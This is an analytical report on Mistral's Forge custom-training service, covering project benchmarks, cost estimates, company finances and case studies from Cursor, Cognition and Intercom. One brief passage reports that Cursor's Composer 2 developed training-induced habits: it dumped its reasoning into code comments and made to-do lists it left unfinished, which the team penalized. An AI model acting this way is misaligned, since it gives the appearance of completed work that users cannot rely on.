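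Most of EVE's training text is publicly available, so the model provides more evidence about specializing in a subject than about training on an organization's private data. The tests are unusually informative because the team compared EVE with its base model and with larger general-purpose models, and gave all of them source documents for one task. Human experts reviewed and refined the questions. All scores are out of 100.

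| Task | Mistral Small 3.2 | EVE | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, one right answer | 83.5 | 96.4 | 94.4 |
| Multiple choice, several right answers | 70.3 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| Detecting false statements | 82.2 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| Written answers, no documents | 91.8 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Written answers, with documents | 71.9 | 78.3 | 86.7 |

Training clearly improved the base model and also slightly raised its general abilities. Without documents, EVE roughly matched GPT-4.1, an impressive result for a model of its size, but it scored eight points below GPT-4.1 when given documents. Mistral's Medium 3.1, which had no extra training in Earth science, scored 86.4 on the same task.

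The last row matters most for EVE's users, because the system retrieved documents in 87% of interactions during its trial. However, AI judges comparing pairs of answers chose EVE's over GPT-4.1's 49% of the time, which is practically a tie. GPT-4.1 was also about a year old when the paper appeared, so a newer model would probably have done better.

The trial ran from September 2025 to March 2026, and its 350 participants sent 2,622 messages, an average of about 7.5 each. Monthly messages fell from 943 to 68. Some decline was likely, because the organizers had asked people to explore the system rather than build it into their daily work. But in a sample of 245 messages near the end, only 188 calls to the language model succeeded. Atrio and colleagues conclude that EVE has high potential but limited operational maturity, with weaknesses in factual reliability and coverage.

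ESA and Mistral signed a letter of intent on 16 September 2026. ESA (2026) describes the letter as a framework for exploring uses of Mistral's models and infrastructure, and cites EVE and an engineering assistant called Orbit as existing work. The announcement doesn't mention Forge or commit ESA to training another model.

### Apollo: filling gaps in Ancient Greek

At the launch, Salamanca told VentureBeat that Mistral had trained a model for a public institution to fill in missing text in its damaged ancient manuscripts. The institution is almost certainly the Austrian Academy of Sciences. The day after Forge's launch, the academy announced Apollo, which it was developing with Mistral and Reply (Austrian Academy of Sciences, 2026). The wider project had begun in October 2025, according to the academy's *Decoding Antiquity*.

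*Apollo Restore* (McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small model trained on about 600 million words of historical Greek, along with transcriptions of papyri and inscriptions. In training, the software hides up to 25 characters, and the model fills them in from the text on both sides. The loss is the usual next-token loss, computed only over the hidden text and its end marker. The model therefore also learns to estimate the length of a gap, which scholars often can't tell from a torn papyrus.

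The team tested Apollo and several general-purpose models on 200 gaps in everyday documents such as letters and receipts. When the models were given the exact length of each gap, Apollo's first suggestion was right 44.7% of the time, compared with 15.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10.3% for GPT-5.1. Without the length, Apollo's first suggestion was still right 36.6% of the time. These averages give equal weight to every gap length from 1 to 20 characters, so the many short gaps, which are easier, don't inflate the scores.

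This is the strongest result for custom training among Mistral's published projects. Newer general-purpose models may do better, but they would have to triple Opus 4.8's score to match it. Salamanca said existing models failed because they had never seen the data, but that can't be the whole explanation. Much of Apollo's training text is openly available, and general-purpose models have probably seen some of it. Practice at filling gaps probably mattered too.

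None of the models could search for similar documents. This might have helped, since receipts and legal records reuse the same phrases. Experts who tried Apollo found that it handled these phrases inconsistently, and the team plans to add retrieval to fix this.

Twenty specialists also judged Apollo's suggestions without knowing where they came from. The paper's headline claim is that Apollo was at least as good as human editors in 77% of cases, but most of that figure comes from cases where the two agreed. On everyday documents, Apollo's first suggestion matched the editor's 63% of the time. In the remaining 37%, the specialists rated Apollo's version as better or equal in 36.7% of their judgements:

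0.63 + 0.37 × 0.367 ≈ 0.77

When Apollo and the editor disagreed, the specialists preferred the editor 55% of the time and Apollo 16%. Apollo's suggestions are still useful to a scholar who wants alternatives to consider. In a philosophical scroll carbonized by Vesuvius, one suggestion helped identify a problem in the published text. Scholars edited the scroll after the team compiled the training data, so Apollo couldn't have memorized their version.

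Apollo saved experts much less time than the advertising suggests. Mistral AI's *Austrian Academy of Sciences and Mistral* (2026) promises restoration in "hours, not years". In the team's timed experiment, experts took a median of 3 minutes per text unaided. With Apollo, they saved an average of 1.3 minutes, but were faster on only 11 of the 20 texts. They also recovered some published restorations that they had missed without it. The experiment used short excerpts, so savings on a whole archive could be larger, but nobody has measured them yet.

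### Projects with little or no published evidence

Ericsson's project is closer to what most companies would want from Forge. Salamanca told VentureBeat that Mistral had customized Codestral to translate old code written in an internal Ericsson language. Engineers needed six months to learn the old system, and a manual migration took a year. She said the model made migration faster and easier to scale, but gave no figures for the improvement.

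Ericsson announced the partnership in February 2026 and called itself a design partner for Mistral's customization platform. It listed code translation as a target, alongside 6G research and AI agents for its networks business. In May, Mistral AI's *Ericsson advances AI for telecom networks with Mistral* (2026) still described the translation as "initial work". Krishna and colleagues' results at Ericsson, described earlier, were for a different task.

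Ericsson should be able to produce good evidence fairly easily. It could run the old and new programs on the same inputs, count how many translations behave identically to the originals, and record how long engineers spend correcting the rest. For comparison, it could repeat the test with an unmodified model that has the language manual and a way to test its code.

The only information about the hedge fund, which uses its own language for quantitative finance, comes from Salamanca's interview. She said reinforcement learning on the fund's own tests gave the fund the competitive edge it needed. A fund has good reasons to keep such results secret, but outsiders can't tell whether the model improved the fund's trading or only scored better on the tests.

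Mistral says DSO's model achieved leading results for its class on tests of Southeast Asian languages, but it doesn't name the tests or the competing models. The best sign that DSO was satisfied is that it has started a second project with Mistral, to build small reasoning models for autonomous systems in the field.

ASML is the hardest of the launch partners to assess. In its launch text, reprinted by FCC Singapore, Mistral says it has worked with all six partners to train models on proprietary data. Mistral hasn't said what ASML's model does or what data it uses. On its ASML customer page, Mistral advertises 70% faster error finding but doesn't attribute this to Forge. The improvement could come from a standard model with access to ASML's documents. ASML owns a stake in Mistral, so independent measurements would be especially useful.

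Samsung and TotalEnergies are also Mistral customers, but they don't add to the evidence for Forge. *Samsung taps Mistral AI models for semiconductor manufacturing* (Daws, 2026) reports that Samsung is deploying Mistral's models on its own premises, which a company can do without training a model. TotalEnergies is on Mistral AI's customer list, but its entry doesn't mention Forge.

### What a fair test would look like

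A fair test would give the same tasks to four systems:

- the base model with retrieval
- the custom model without retrieval
- the custom model with retrieval
- the best available general-purpose model with retrieval

The first and third differ only in training, so comparing them isolates its effect. The second shows whether the custom model can do without a search system. The fourth is what the customer could buy instead. If security rules forbid a closed model, the customer should use the best open-weight model it can run. A closed model is still worth testing on material that isn't secret, to see how much performance the customer loses without it.

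None of the three published projects includes all four, although EVE comes close.

| Comparison | Phoenix | EVE | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified base model on the specialist task | No | Yes | No |
| Base model with documents | No | Yes | No |
| Leading closed model | No | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 |
| Leading closed model with documents | No | GPT-4.1 | No |

EVE's test with documents also skipped the search step, because the team supplied the right documents directly. In real use, the search might miss them. A full test should let each system search the same archive, with the same permissions and time limit, and record each answer's cost and accuracy.

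Test questions should come from people who didn't help prepare the training data, and preferably from real work done after training finished. Otherwise the custom model may have an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of question. The HTX team removed text that overlapped with its tests, but both its training questions and its legal test drew on official Singaporean material.

Humans should grade at least some of the answers, since AI judges can disagree badly. When Atrio and colleagues tried two new judges on the task with documents, Claude put a Qwen model seven points ahead of EVE, while Gemini put EVE eight points ahead of the Qwen model.

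The customer can also get more information from a small test by looking at each question separately. Suppose the pump firm's custom model answers 85% of 400 questions correctly and the base model 82%, both with retrieval. That is a difference of 12 questions. Let b be the number that only the custom model got right, and c the number that only the base model got right:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If b is 36 and c is 24, z is only 1.5, so the firm needs more questions. If b is 16 and c is 4, the overall scores are the same but z is 2.7, which is good evidence that training helped.

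Four systems would produce 1,600 answers. At three minutes each, an engineer could grade them in 80 hours, which would cost about €8,000 at the daily rate used earlier, compared with €48,000 for retraining. The firm can also start with the two systems that need no training and stop there if either answers nearly every question correctly.

### Has Mistral published such a comparison?

In March 2026, Patience asked whether Mistral would publish tests within two quarters that compare Forge-trained models with OpenAI and Google models that use retrieval. That period ended in September, and Mistral doesn't appear to have published such a test for any model it describes as trained with Forge.

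The EVE paper, which has two Mistral employees among its authors, comes closest to testing whether custom training helps when models already have the relevant documents. It compares a custom Mistral model with an OpenAI model under those conditions, and the OpenAI model scored higher. Apollo shows that custom training can produce a large advantage on an unusual task, but the competing models had no documents to consult. Mistral has published no comparison for the tasks it emphasizes when selling Forge to companies, such as translating old code or applying internal engineering standards.

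## What Forge costs, and its place in Mistral's business

Mistral doesn't publish a price for Forge, and no price or contract value appears to have become public since the launch. Salamanca told VentureBeat that customers pay a licence fee for the platform, plus optional fees for data work and for forward-deployed scientists, but she gave no amounts. Mistral doesn't charge for computing when customers train on their own machines. It also sells its engineers' help through Amazon's cloud marketplace, but the listing offers only custom pricing.

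It is also unclear whether the licence fee depends on the number of users, chips or models, and whether customers must keep paying to use the finished model. On its pricing page, Mistral AI says that commercial use on a customer's own machines requires a Mistral licence, and describes Apache 2.0 as covering research and individual use. That is wrong, because Apache 2.0 also allows commercial use of models such as Small 4. Customers could well have to keep paying for a custom version of a proprietary Mistral model.

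Two published figures give a rough idea of the scale of Forge's costs. In September 2026, Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* reported that Mistral had more than 125 customers and expected $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. That is an average of at most $8 million per customer, for everything Mistral sells. Mistral also charges EU customers €180 an hour for help with moving to another supplier, and its scientists' time probably costs more.

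### What the pump firm would pay

The table estimates what the pump firm would spend on a custom version of Small 4 that answers 10,000 questions a month. It uses the chip prices and the €800 daily rate from earlier examples, converted at €0.86 to the dollar. The 150 days of data preparation are a guess, and the real number would depend on the state of the archive.

| Item | What it covers | Cost |
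|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 150 working days of sorting manuals, fixing bad scans and settling contradictions | €120,000 |
| Training staff | Two engineers for six weeks | €48,000 |
| Training chips | Synthetic text, one full run and some trial runs | €20,000 |
| Testing | Writing 400 questions and grading 1,600 answers | €28,000 |
| Serving | Four rented H100 chips for a year | €83,000 |
| Retraining after a year | Two engineers for six weeks, and chips | €51,000 |

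The total is €350,000 before the firm pays Mistral anything. People's time makes up 70% of it, and the chips for training and retraining about 7%. In Thomson Reuters' project, the final training run took an even smaller share, about 1% of the budget. CostBench's *All Mistral AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing* puts data preparation at 50–70% of the cost and training compute at 5–15%, but gives no data to support these shares.

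Mistral's scientists could easily be the largest cost. At €180 an hour, two of them working full-time for six months would cost about €317,000, nearly doubling the total. The AWS listing includes knowledge transfer to the customer's team, which would make the next round of training cheaper.

The firm has to pay for its four chips even when they are idle, while customers of a shared service pay only for what they use. Spheron's *Mistral API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs* gives Mistral's price for Large 3 as $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. If each question takes 5,000 tokens of input, including retrieved passages, and 500 of output, 10,000 questions a month cost about $33, compared with $8,000 for the four chips. Repeated searching might raise the $33 tenfold, but the total would still be far below $8,000. A firm that has to keep everything on its own machines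 would pay for chips even if it didn't customize a model, so for that firm serving isn't an extra cost of customization.

In the earlier example, training raised the share of correct answers from 70% to 85%, and each wrong answer cost the firm €20. The improvement is worth €360,000 in the first year, against costs of €299,000 without retraining. If Mistral's fees exceed about €60,000, the firm loses money that year. In the second year, training adds only six points to the new base model's score. That is worth €144,000, while serving and retraining cost €134,000.

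The pump firm is probably too small for Forge, at least at these volumes. With ten times as many questions, it would get ten times the benefit, and most of the costs would hardly change. That helps explain why Mistral sells mainly to very large organizations.

### Why Mistral sells it

Mistral can't win most of these customers on general capability. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* that Mistral's models weren't competitive with the best from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or with some Chinese models. Large 4 has since narrowed the gap with the Chinese developers but remains well behind the American ones. Mensch said in October that Mistral would catch up with the American companies within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

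That would be difficult. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Nolan that the leaders' real advantage is being able to test new ideas quickly and repeatedly, which takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which Nolan put at $47 billion, pays for far more computing power than Mistral can afford.

With Forge, Mistral can compete on control and on help from its staff instead. Control became easier to sell in June, when the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model for two weeks. European companies and governments were trying to get Mythos at the time because it could find security flaws. A bank with its own copy of a weaker model could have kept using it during the cutoff.

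Custom training also keeps customers for longer, since a customer that has spent a year training a Mistral model with Mistral's staff has good reasons to renew. Janiewicz, who is in charge of sales, told Nolan that most of Mistral's customers have "very large strategic" contracts lasting several years, and that these are more profitable than short pilot projects. Mistral hasn't published profit margins that would confirm the difference in profitability.

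Forge could also bring business to Mistral Compute, the company's own cloud service, which took on its first outside customers in March 2026, according to Mistral AI. The company said in August that most customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts. Mistral earns nothing from the chips those customers use. Lacroix told TechCrunch that Mistral advises Forge customers on infrastructure but leaves the choice to them. Mistral has a financial interest in that advice because it sells computing capacity itself.

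Training alone won't fill that capacity. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks financing Mistral's data centre near Paris, says the loan paid for 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. HTX's Phoenix, one of the largest custom models Mistral has described, needed about 640,000 chip-hours of pre-training on the older H100. Even if a GB300 were no faster, the whole site could do that in two days. Running finished models takes up more computing time. The pump firm's four chips would run for a combined 35,000 hours a year, about six times the chip-hours needed to generate its synthetic text and train on it.

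### Software or consulting?

VentureBeat and TechCrunch compare the embedded scientists to the engineers of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. Palantir's engineers worked inside customers' organizations, connected their databases and built the tools they needed. The company then turned the tools that many customers wanted into standard products. This eventually made Palantir very profitable, but its first full-year profit came in 2023, 20 years after it started.

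A consulting firm can sell only the hours its people work, while a software company can supply another licence for existing software at very little cost. At €180 an hour, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, one scientist brings in about €317,000. To add $100 million a year from consulting, Mistral would have to hire about 270 more scientists and keep them all busy.

Forge will grow like a software business only if each new project needs less of the scientists' time than the last. Some of the work should get quicker because Mistral can reuse its training settings, its methods for dividing a run among many chips, and its software for cleaning scans. Agents will save more time if they can choose settings and run experiments reliably.

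Other work has to be redone for every customer. Somebody has to read the pump firm's contradictory bulletins, and what that person learns won't help a bank. Palantir could reuse a database connector with its next customer, but much of a custom model's value comes from confidential data that Mistral can't reuse. Retraining customers' models when a new base model appears brings in more revenue, but it also takes more labour.

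For now, Forge is probably closer to consulting. Mistral doesn't publish the split between licence fees and service fees, which would be the best evidence. Its hiring is only a rough guide, because the available figure includes salespeople. The recruitment tracker Zeki Data told Nolan that a third of Mistral's 168 open jobs were in selling to and working with large companies.

Scientists are also hard to keep. Devendra Singh Chaplot, who led Mistral's work on models that handle images as well as text, left for Elon Musk's xAI just before the launch. VentureBeat sees Forge as a way to keep such people's expertise in a product after they leave. Mistral can do this with its training software, but less easily with what an embedded scientist learns about a customer's model. That scientist may be the only person at Mistral who knows why the pump firm's model confuses two kinds of seal.

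### Revenue, funding and ASML's stake

The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported in early 2026 that Mistral's annualized revenue had risen from $20 million to more than $400 million in a year. About 60% came from Europe. Governments are part of this growth. For example, TIME (2026) reported that the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral in January.

At the Forge launch in March, Mensch said Mistral was on track to pass $1 billion in annual recurring revenue during 2026. Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, told Landauro and Howcroft in September that the company was still on track. Mistral doesn't appear to have announced reaching the target since then.

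Mistral's $1 billion target is for annual recurring revenue, which is usually the latest month's recurring revenue multiplied by twelve, not for total sales in 2026. To reach it, Mistral would need about $83 million of recurring revenue in December. If the annualized figure grew at a constant percentage rate from $400 million in January to $1 billion in December, revenue for the year would be about $650 million. Mistral hasn't disclosed how much of its revenue comes from Forge.

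Investors have priced in a lot of further growth. The €3 billion round in September 2026 valued Mistral at about €21 billion ($24 billion), which is 24 times the recurring revenue it hoped to have by December. Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion was about 21 times the revenue figure Nolan gave. Bergqvist said Mistral wasn't in talks about a stock-market listing.

ASML put €1.3 billion into the €1.7 billion round of September 2025, which gave it about 11% of Mistral. Its stake is now probably somewhat above 9.5%, roughly what it would have fallen to if ASML had bought none of the new shares issued a year later. Mistral lists ASML among the investors in that later round but doesn't say how much ASML invested. Samsung, another customer, led the later round with the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity. HSBC, also a customer, is one of the seven banks that financed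 the chips near Paris.

### Selling data centres in advance

According to Linklaters, the Paris chips bring Mistral's capacity to 44 megawatts, and the company wants 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. In August 2026, Mistral announced plans for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50–60 billion. Mistral's September round raised about $3.5 billion, so most of the money for this expansion will have to come from lenders and customers.

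The loan for the Paris chips was a limited-recourse loan, which means the banks rely mainly on the chips and the income from them for repayment. Lenders will finance such projects more readily if customers have already promised to pay. Mistral therefore sells European Compute Units, which commit a customer to several years of payments in return for capacity that Mistral will build. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, names the first five buyers:

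- ASML
- Amadeus, a Spanish company that runs booking systems for the travel industry
- Capgemini, a French IT services company
- Caisse des Dépôts, a financial institution owned by the French state
- CMA CGM, a French shipping company

The headline is overstated, because Mistral hasn't disclosed how much of the planned gigawatt the five customers have bought. According to Stanciuc, they commit for around five years and can't leave early, so they bear much of the risk if Mistral builds late. ASML's order, like its early use of Forge, is weaker evidence of demand because ASML owns part of Mistral. The same applies to Caisse des Dépôts, a public institution, because the French government has political reasons to want Mistral to succeed.

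Microsoft's order is more convincing because Microsoft has its own data centres and can rent from many other suppliers. In July, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a multibillion-dollar agreement under which Microsoft will use part of Mistral's European capacity, including thousands of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. An American company will therefore use some of the capacity that Mistral promotes as a way for Europe to depend less on American companies.

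Renting out chips could eventually bring Mistral more revenue than Forge, but it requires far more capital and leaves Mistral with expensive hardware if demand falls. Customers can use Compute Units for any product on Mistral Compute, so a company that has already committed to five years of payments might train a custom model there at little extra cost. The pump firm has no reason to commit, because it needs only about 5,600 chip-hours for its synthetic text and first full training run and can rent those by the hour.

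## Do organizations need their own models? The argument, premise by premise

In her launch interview with VentureBeat, Salamanca accepted that existing models "can get you very far". Her argument for training was about competition. Rivals can use the same models, so a company that wants to get ahead has to put its own information into one. Spelled out in full, the case for Forge has five premises:

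1. The organization has valuable knowledge that general-purpose models lack.
2. Giving a model that knowledge as documents isn't enough.
3. Training closes the gap for less than the improvement is worth.
4. The improvement outlasts the next general-purpose model.
5. A platform such as Forge is the best way to do the training.

An organization should buy Forge for this reason only if all five premises are true in its case. If each independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17%.

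### 1. Knowledge that general-purpose models lack

Every large organization has private knowledge, but it's harder to show how much worse general-purpose models perform without it. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) offers some evidence. The company licensed private code from real businesses and gave AI agents ten tasks in that code, such as getting billing right or calculating taxes. The best of eight setups, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 working in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of attempts.

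Ten tasks is a very small sample, and the low score may have little to do with the code being private, since the agents could read the code they were working on. Models also struggle with difficult work on public code. The best model scored 45.5% on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which uses tasks from open-source projects. The two tests are scored differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but much of the difficulty probably comes from the work itself.

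The knowledge also has to be in a state a model can learn from. Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, cites a Futurum survey from the first half of 2026 in which 42% of respondents spent more than half their time maintaining and organizing data instead of using it. The survey didn't measure how many companies have data good enough for training.

*Cloudera partners frontier AI lab Mistral to bolster AI readiness* (Tredger, 2026) reports that 89% of IT leaders surveyed in Europe, the Middle East and Africa said they knew where all their data was, but only 26% said it was fully governed, meaning roughly that clear rules cover its quality and use. Cloudera, which ran the survey, sells data-management software and benefits from publicizing the problem.

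Patience says that Forge's data-preparation tools make a project easier to start but don't solve the governance problem.

### 2. Documents aren't enough

The experiments described earlier support this premise for unfamiliar programming languages and consistent behaviour, but much less for facts, where training beat retrieval only narrowly and combining them worked best.

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, also relies on documents for the facts and on training to improve how the model uses them. Its AI agent, Fin, uses separate models to search a customer's documents and rank the results. Apex, a model Intercom trained itself, then writes the answer from those documents. According to the company, Apex asks for clarification instead of guessing, and passes a question to a human when it can't answer.

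In response to Forge's launch, Patience also raised a broader objection, asking whether the base model matters less when an agent can use any leading model and fetch whatever it needs. Agents can search, run programs and query databases, often through MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools and data using a common standard. Salamanca, answering a similar question, said that "no MCP server would ever solve" some of her customers' problems. She added that agents often need training too, for example in how to reason through a task or handle particular kinds of document.

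She gave no measurements, but the coding company Cursor has published some. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The team continued its pre-training on code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions. The model practised with the finished product's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input.

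The table compares the trained model, Composer 2, with the original Kimi. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Kimi in Cursor's harness | Kimi, as Moonshot reported it | Composer 2 in Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | Not reported | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On CursorBench, training added 25 points while the tools stayed the same, so Salamanca is right that a model can need training even when it has good tools. CursorBench is also the test most like the training, since Cursor built it from its own engineers' coding sessions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi scored about eight points higher when Moonshot tested it than when Cursor did, and that difference is nearly as large as the gain from training.

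Results for Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also show how much the harness matters. The model scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 67 and 65 in their own developers' harnesses, but both scored below Composer 2.5 in Cursor's harness.

Better coordination between agents can also replace some spending on models. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor had large groups of agents build the database program SQLite from scratch. Improving how the agents coordinated produced similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

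The objection from agents therefore gives companies a good reason to improve a model's tools before training it. Tools are usually cheaper to change, and a company can keep them when it switches models.

### 3. The improvement is worth the cost

Training can pay for itself by making answers cheaper, even if it doesn't make them better. In results from early July 2026, Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a revised version of CursorBench, at an average of $0.55 per task. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting scored 64.3% at $4.37. Over a million tasks, Composer 2.5 would be $3.8 million cheaper. These are list prices, so the difference is what a customer would save, not what running the model costs Cursor.

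Independent testing supports the claim that Composer is cheap. On the index where it scored 63, Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

Intercom's figures show how much volume a company may need for its own model to be worthwhile. VentureBeat reports, using Intercom's own numbers, that Apex 1.0 fully resolved 73.1% of customers' issues, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Fin handled about two million conversations a week, so two percentage points would mean about 40,000 more resolved issues each week. Intercom's standard price has been $0.99 per resolution, so the improvement would be worth about $2 million a year.

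Intercom's AI group, which it said had 60 people at the time, almost certainly costs more than that. The group also does other work, and Intercom says Apex is much cheaper to run than general-purpose models, so the project may still pay for itself. But the pump firm gets only 10,000 questions a month, and Fin handles more than 800 times as many conversations. The pump firm would need a much larger improvement per question to justify even a small team.

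Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* reports that a large gaming customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75% when Apex replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0. Sonnet 4.0 was already several versions old, so Intercom could have got part of that improvement by switching to a newer general-purpose model. The two-point lead over GPT-5.4 is a better measure of what training added.

Training also takes continuing attention from specialists. Cursor's team watched Composer 2 for bad habits and added new rewards when it found them. At one stage, the model started leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. The team also penalized it for creating to-do lists and leaving the items unfinished. A company without people who can notice and correct such problems would have to pay Mistral's scientists to do it.

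### 4. The improvement lasts

#### BloombergGPT

The best-known warning against custom models is BloombergGPT. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, described it in a paper on 30 March 2023. Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on 569 billion tokens, with a budget of about 1.3 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks.

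OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the BloombergGPT paper appeared. Later that year, Li and colleagues compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT got 43%. GPT-4 was also much better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial documents, scoring 61 to GPT-4's 57.

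This story doesn't prove that general-purpose models will always overtake specialized ones, though people often cite it as proof. Bloomberg started from random weights and used far less computing power than OpenAI. A company today can start from a strong open-weight model, so it doesn't have to match a leading developer's pre-training. BloombergGPT also contained little that was exclusive to Bloomberg. Most of its financial text came from public web pages, and Bloomberg's own articles made up less than 1% of the training data. We can therefore infer little from it about a company that trains on a large private archive.

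#### Cursor

Cursor provides a better test, because it started from an open-weight model and trained on tasks very close to its customers' work. These are the July results on the revised CursorBench:

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base model | 31.9% | $0.87 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, Moonshot's later model | 52.7% | $1.92 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
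| Claude Fable 5, highest setting | 72.9% | $18.02 |

Composer 2 came out in March and scored 20 points higher than its base model. By July, Moonshot had a newer model that scored as well as Composer 2 without any of Cursor's training. Composer 2's accuracy advantage had lasted about four months at most, although it was still less than a third of the newer model's price.

Cursor regained the lead over Moonshot by training again. It built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 but used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, many of them harder, which added another 11 points. Fable 5 still scored almost ten points higher than Composer 2.5, at about 33 times the cost per task.

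Cursor then moved away from adapting open models. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor's next model would be trained from scratch, use 10 to 20 times as much computing as its earlier ones, and handle more than coding. That model may be Grok 4.5, which SpaceX released in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceX trained it alongside Cursor.

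Few companies could do what Cursor did. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) puts Cursor's annualized revenue at nearly $2.6 billion when SpaceX agreed to buy the company for $60 billion.

#### Cognition

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, started training models for speed and price as well as accuracy. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* reports that SWE-1.6 had become the most popular model in Windsurf, the company's coding editor. Cognition released SWE-2 on 10 September 2026. According to LLM Reference, a directory of AI models, Cognition built SWE-2 by training Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning.

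Seven weeks later, Cognition published a harder version of its own coding test. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions leave out more, so a model has to work out the project's conventions and look for other places where the same bug occurs.

| Model | Previous version (1.1) | Harder version (2.0) |
|---|---|---|
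| Kimi K3, the base model | 44.2% | 17.7% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |

Cognition's training added about six points on both versions, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar and harder work. But SWE-2's gap to Opus 5.5 grew from under 5 points on the older tasks to almost 22 on the newer ones, where it also fell behind Gemini. A company testing SWE-2 only on the older tasks would have thought the model nearly matched the best general-purpose one. These results are especially credible because Cognition published them about its own product.

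#### Intercom

Intercom has benefited from both better general-purpose models and its own training. Fortune (2024) reported that Fin 2 reached an average resolution rate of 51% after Intercom switched from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude. By spring 2026, the best general-purpose models reached 71% in Intercom's comparison, and Apex added two points to that. Most of the progress therefore came from something other than Apex. General-purpose models account for only part of the 20-point rise, because Intercom also improved the rest of Fin in the meantime.

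Intercom has also had to keep training. Apex 2.0 combines a stronger base model with new post-training data and produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0, the only model Intercom compares it with. But Intercom reports that another of its models, for multi-step tasks, resolves 15% more issues than Claude Sonnet 5.

In all three companies, the improvement lasted because they kept paying for training. A buyer should therefore treat training as an annual cost, as in the pump firm's budget. A one-off project makes sense only if it pays for itself before the next good base model is released. Training on private facts stays useful for longer, but retrieval usually handles those facts well.

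### 5. Forge is the best way to train

Cursor's research supports Mistral's argument that companies benefit from more than the simple fine-tuning services they used to buy. The team gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pre-training on code, followed by the same later training. The models that predicted code better after the first stages also did better after reinforcement learning. A platform that handles all these stages could therefore achieve more than one that offers only supervised fine-tuning.

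But Cursor and Cognition reached their results without Forge, and both chose base models that Forge may not be able to train. Cursor chose Kimi after testing several models on its own code and on their coding knowledge. It could not have used Kimi if it had been limited to Mistral's models.

Mistral could fairly reply that these companies have teams that most of its customers lack. A bank or a manufacturer may find it easier to pay for Mistral's scientists for a year than to recruit 50 researchers. Forge also runs on the customer's own machines. Companies that want help have fewer alternatives now that OpenAI has withdrawn from self-serve fine-tuning.

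Even with outside help, an organization still has to do the hardest part itself, which is creating realistic training tasks and tests. Intercom says that even an elite team couldn't reproduce Apex without Intercom's private tests, which it built from billions of records of customer-service interactions. Cursor also stresses how closely its training tasks matched its customers' real work. Mistral can show the pump firm how to run reinforcement learning, but only the firm can supply realistic repair jobs and decide what counts as a good repair. The firm isn't ready to buy Forge until it has collected these, and once it has, it can take them to any supplier.

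### What analysts expected, and what surveys show

Four analysts commented in the days after the launch, before there were any results to judge. One of them, Patience, thinks the market is real but narrow. He sees a good case for custom training in drug research, chip design, specialized legal analysis and classified defence work, where expert knowledge gives an organization an advantage. He says most companies need only a model that is accurate enough and has reliable access to their own information.

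The other three spoke to CIO for *Mistral launches Forge to help enterprises build their own AI models*, published on 18 March 2026. eWeek credits a similar assessment to Computerworld, a sister publication of CIO that probably ran the same article.

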